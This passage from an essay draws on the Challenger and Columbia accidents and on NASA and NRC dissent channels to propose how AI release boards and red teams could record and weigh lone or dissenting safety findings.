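But a status explanation does not fit Boisjoly and Thompson, who repeatedly contradicted their superiors to their faces. Hiding names would not have helped them, since everyone already knew their views and the managers made the decision anyway. Boisjoly did not think his managers knew more about O-rings than he did, but he testified that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide. The Commission attributed Thiokol's reversal to the company's desire to accommodate a major customer.

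Schedules also played a part. Mulloy reportedly asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that the quote was taken out of context, and that he had been objecting to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. For Columbia, the pressure came from NASA's promise to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. By December 2002 the schedule had no slack left. Ham was also responsible for preparing the next shuttle launch, which NASA would have had to delay if foam turned out to be dangerous. Many of her questions about the strike were really about that next flight.

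Reporting lines made the problem worse. Rocha sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's own chain of command, so managers assumed that engineers wanted it but the mission did not need it. Ham's team was supposed to meet every day but met only five times in the 16-day mission. In 1986, Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had opposed the launch but told nobody higher up, because he was outside the reporting channel.

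We cannot tell from two accidents how much each cause contributed, but a rule for handling inconclusive evidence might have helped whatever the cause. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but in both cases managers in effect asked them to prove that it was unsafe. Lund admitted that he did not notice the reversal until days later. A release board could guard against such a reversal by writing down, before it sees any results, what it will do if the evidence is inconclusive.

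Including safety staff in meetings does not ensure that they will challenge decisions. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference before the Challenger launch. Safety representatives attended meetings during Columbia's final flight, but they listened and agreed. When NASA's most senior safety official was asked about obtaining images of the possible damage to Columbia, he deferred to the shuttle's managers.

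### Formal channels for dissent

After Columbia, NASA made two changes to its rules. The first created technical authorities, which NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe as an independent check on programmes, based on one of the Columbia board's recommendations. Separate authorities for engineering, safety and health are each responsible for certain technical requirements. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, programme managers must follow an authority's directions about those requirements, whereas Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint. A manager who disagrees can ask for a review at a higher level.

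The second change, which NASA (2013) also traced to the Columbia board, gave individuals a protected way to disagree. Under the original rules in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a dissent needed a sound rationale, and the dissenter had to consider it important enough for higher management to review and had to request a formal record and resolution. "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" did not qualify. This exclusion keeps out trivial complaints, but it could also keep out the objection of a tester who might say the same thing after an hour of arguing with her department head.

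NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes the current version of the agency's dissent process. NASA renamed the process "Formal Dissent" in 2020, a name that distinguishes it from everyday disagreement. The technical authorities guide a dissent through the process, and it can rise level by level to the head of the agency.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff who help write or review a draft document can file a "non-concurrence" before the agency adopts it. Once the agency has taken an official position, an employee can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. The rules are in the agency's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023).

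| | NASA formal dissent | NRC differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | An individual who thinks a decision is against NASA's interests | Nearly all employees, and contractors |
| Who decides | Higher-level managers, up to the head of NASA | An office director, regional administrator or deputy, after an independent expert panel reports |
| Appeal | To each higher level | To the executive director or the commissioners, but only for employees |
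| Target time | "Timely" | 135 working days, plus 77 for an appeal |
| Protection | No "retribution or suppression" | Ban on reprisals, and confidential filing through a manager |

Several features of the NRC programme deal with rank. The dissenter can suggest members for the panel that reviews her case. Her managers must give her working time to prepare it and may not hold it against her in performance reviews. If she wants confidentiality, a manager can submit the opinion for her and pass messages back and forth, although her identity might still be disclosed under public-records law. The programme does not accept anonymous submissions. The NRC may reward a dissent that proves valuable, but the dissenter must carry out her assigned work on the final decision even if she still disagrees with it.

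In most cases, an employee must discuss the problem with her supervisor or other managers before filing. This probably settles many disagreements quickly, but it also means a nervous employee has to face the people she disagrees with before the formal process protects her.

There is little public evidence about how well these channels work. NASA says it has numerous examples of dissenting opinions that led to improvements, but these examples cannot show how many people kept quiet. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) records plans to clarify what technical authorities do and to tell staff how to escalate a dissent, which suggests that some employees still did not know these things fifteen years after the Columbia accident.

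Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) filed no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, judging by an NRC chart. That is a small number for an agency with thousands of employees. It could mean that informal discussion works well, or that people are afraid to file. The agency completed a study of reprisals and their chilling effect in 2018, and drew on it when revising the rules in 2023. In 2025, former commissioners, senior officials and staff met to discuss how to improve the programme, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

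Status may also distort evaluations of dissent channels. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *2002 Special Review Panel Report* (2002) came from a group of one deputy director, four senior managers and one union representative. People who have never needed a dissent channel may find it hard to see what deters others from using one.

*Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found few public cases in which a dissent channel had led a US agency to change or seriously reconsider a policy. It distinguishes channels that only make sure leaders hear about a dissent from those that investigate the dispute and reach a conclusion. Channels that investigate exist mostly in agencies where the disputes are technical. An AI company's disputes about safeguards are also largely technical, so it has good reason to choose a channel that investigates.

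A dissent channel for model releases could not copy the NRC's timetable. If a tester had filed an NRC-style dissent on 30 October 2026, when SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, a decision would have been due in May 2027. OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026. Reviewers would need to decide a dissent within days, or the developer would have to delay the release.

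### Who can overrule an AI release board

AI companies' release boards mostly advise, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership appointed the group's members and chair. The chief executive or a designee made the final decision on a release. A committee of the board of directors could review such decisions, and the board could reverse them. The group therefore had less formal power than a NASA technical authority, whose directions bind a programme manager unless someone higher up overrules them.

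Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to share the decision, the reports behind it and feedback from staff with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. An employee's objection could therefore reach people who did not run the company day to day. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 named internal councils that could approve its safety plans, but did not list their members or explain how they settled disagreements.

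None of these three policies required a release body to record which members disagreed and why, and OpenAI's more recent Frontier Governance Framework doesn't either. A board of directors that receives a single agreed recommendation is therefore in much the same position as Lucas at five in the morning, because it may not know there is a disagreement to look into before deciding whether to overrule a release.

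OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff ways to report breaches of their safety policies, and Anthropic allowed anonymous reports. But a tester may think the safeguards are too weak even if her colleagues followed the policy when they approved them. The NRC sends allegations of misconduct to its inspector general and professional disagreements to an expert panel. AI companies could also handle the two separately.

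Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to hire the auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what the auditors should check. A useful standard would require each company to keep the first written judgment of every member of its release board. An auditor could then compare these judgments with the final recommendation to see whose objections, if any, had disappeared.

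An outside auditor may not be independent in practice. Thiokol was an outside company, and it changed its advice to please a customer. An auditor who hopes for another contract is in a similar position, unless the audited company's board of directors appoints the auditor and receives the report directly.

### How a red team chooses its findings

Several people handle a red team's finding before it reaches a release board. A tester notices something and writes it up, a colleague may try to reproduce it, and someone rates its severity. A lead then merges duplicates, ranks what remains and drafts a summary, and the developer usually gets to respond. A finding can be lost at any of these steps, and only the first depends mainly on the tester's skill.

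Testers with different backgrounds notice different problems. A biologist can tell whether a model's answer to a technical question would work, while a lay tester might be alarmed by nonsense or reassured by a polite tone. But lay testers ask what ordinary users ask, and they may notice that an answer is humiliating or easy to misread, which a specialist who is only checking the facts could miss.

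Suppose an expert has a 50% chance of noticing a given technical problem and a 10% chance of noticing an everyday one, while a lay tester's chances are 5% and 30%. If the members work independently, teams of six would perform as follows.

| Team | Technical problem: at least one notices | Everyday problem: at least one notices | Technical problem: two or more notice | Everyday problem: two or more notice |
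|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experts | 98% | 47% | 89% | 11% |
| Three experts, three lay testers | 89% | 75% | 55% | 35% |
| Six lay testers | 26% | 88% | 3% | 58% |

*Chances in a hypothetical red team*

Only the mixed team catches most problems of both kinds, but many of its findings come from a single person. If the lead reports only problems that at least two testers have found, the team's chance of reporting a technical problem falls from 89% to 55%, and of reporting an everyday one from 75% to 35%. A company that recruits a varied team and then treats lone findings as doubtful loses much of the benefit of that variety. Asking a second person to try to reproduce a lone finding makes more sense than waiting for someone else to find the same problem by chance.

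Some findings don't fit a company's existing categories. In a 2024 paper on external red teaming, OpenAI described a step after testing in which staff decide whether an example breaks an existing policy or whether the policy needs to change. Lay testers' findings are probably more likely to need a new policy, since specialists usually test for dangers the company has already listed. If the lead sorts findings by existing category, a new kind of problem may end up under "other" at the back of the report.

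Severity ratings give the lead's opinion more influence than it may seem to have. Many teams score a finding by multiplying its potential harm by its likelihood. Suppose both scales run from 1 to 5 and the summary includes findings that score 8 or more. A junior tester gives the missing refusals 5 for harm and 2 for likelihood, a score of 10. The lead agrees about the harm but thinks the model's other safeguards make an incident very unlikely, so he or she gives 1 for likelihood, a score of 5. The two scores average 7.5, so a one-point disagreement about likelihood, which neither of them has tested, keeps the finding out of the summary.

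The lead may be right, so the report should not simply use the tester's score. It can include any finding scored above the cut-off by someone who examined the evidence, along with the lead's reason for scoring it lower. The release board can then ask for a test of the other safeguards. This makes the report longer, and a team with hundreds of findings would have to put most of them in an appendix.

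Taking the team lead out of the ranking does not solve the problem by itself. The US Army's *Red Team Handbook* describes an exercise called "5 Will Get You 25", in which each participant writes an idea on an unsigned card. Participants swap cards and score them from 1 to 5 for five rounds, then add up each card's scores. Rank has little influence because nobody knows whose card is whose. But an idea that one person scores 5 and the other four score 1 gets a total of 9, while an idea that everybody scores 3 gets 15. So although the exercise is good at showing what a group thinks is important, it is a poor way to find a danger that only one member understands.

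STAR, a Google DeepMind red-teaming method from 2024, gives testers specific instructions about what to examine, so that they cover more of the possible problems, and matches them to harms that affect their own demographic group. When two raters disagree widely about a conversation, a third reads their ratings and reasons before giving a judgment. This arbitrator is another rater, not a senior lead, and has to consider the dissenting rater's reasons as well as the score. The earlier ratings can still influence the arbitrator, so a team could ask for an independent rating before sharing them. STAR settles only the rating, so the team would also need a rule for deciding whether a disputed finding goes into the report.

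The last risk is that the summary will leave out important doubts. The manager who briefed Ham's team on the foam strike omitted the doubts people had raised an hour earlier, and he may not have realised that they were the most important part. A red-team lead who has one page to brief executives faces the same difficulty. The person who made a finding should see how the summary describes it before the report goes out, and be able to attach a short correction under her own name, or under a number if the team works anonymously. The summary should also list what the team lacked the time or access to test, since the release board may otherwise take the lack of a finding to mean that there is no problem.
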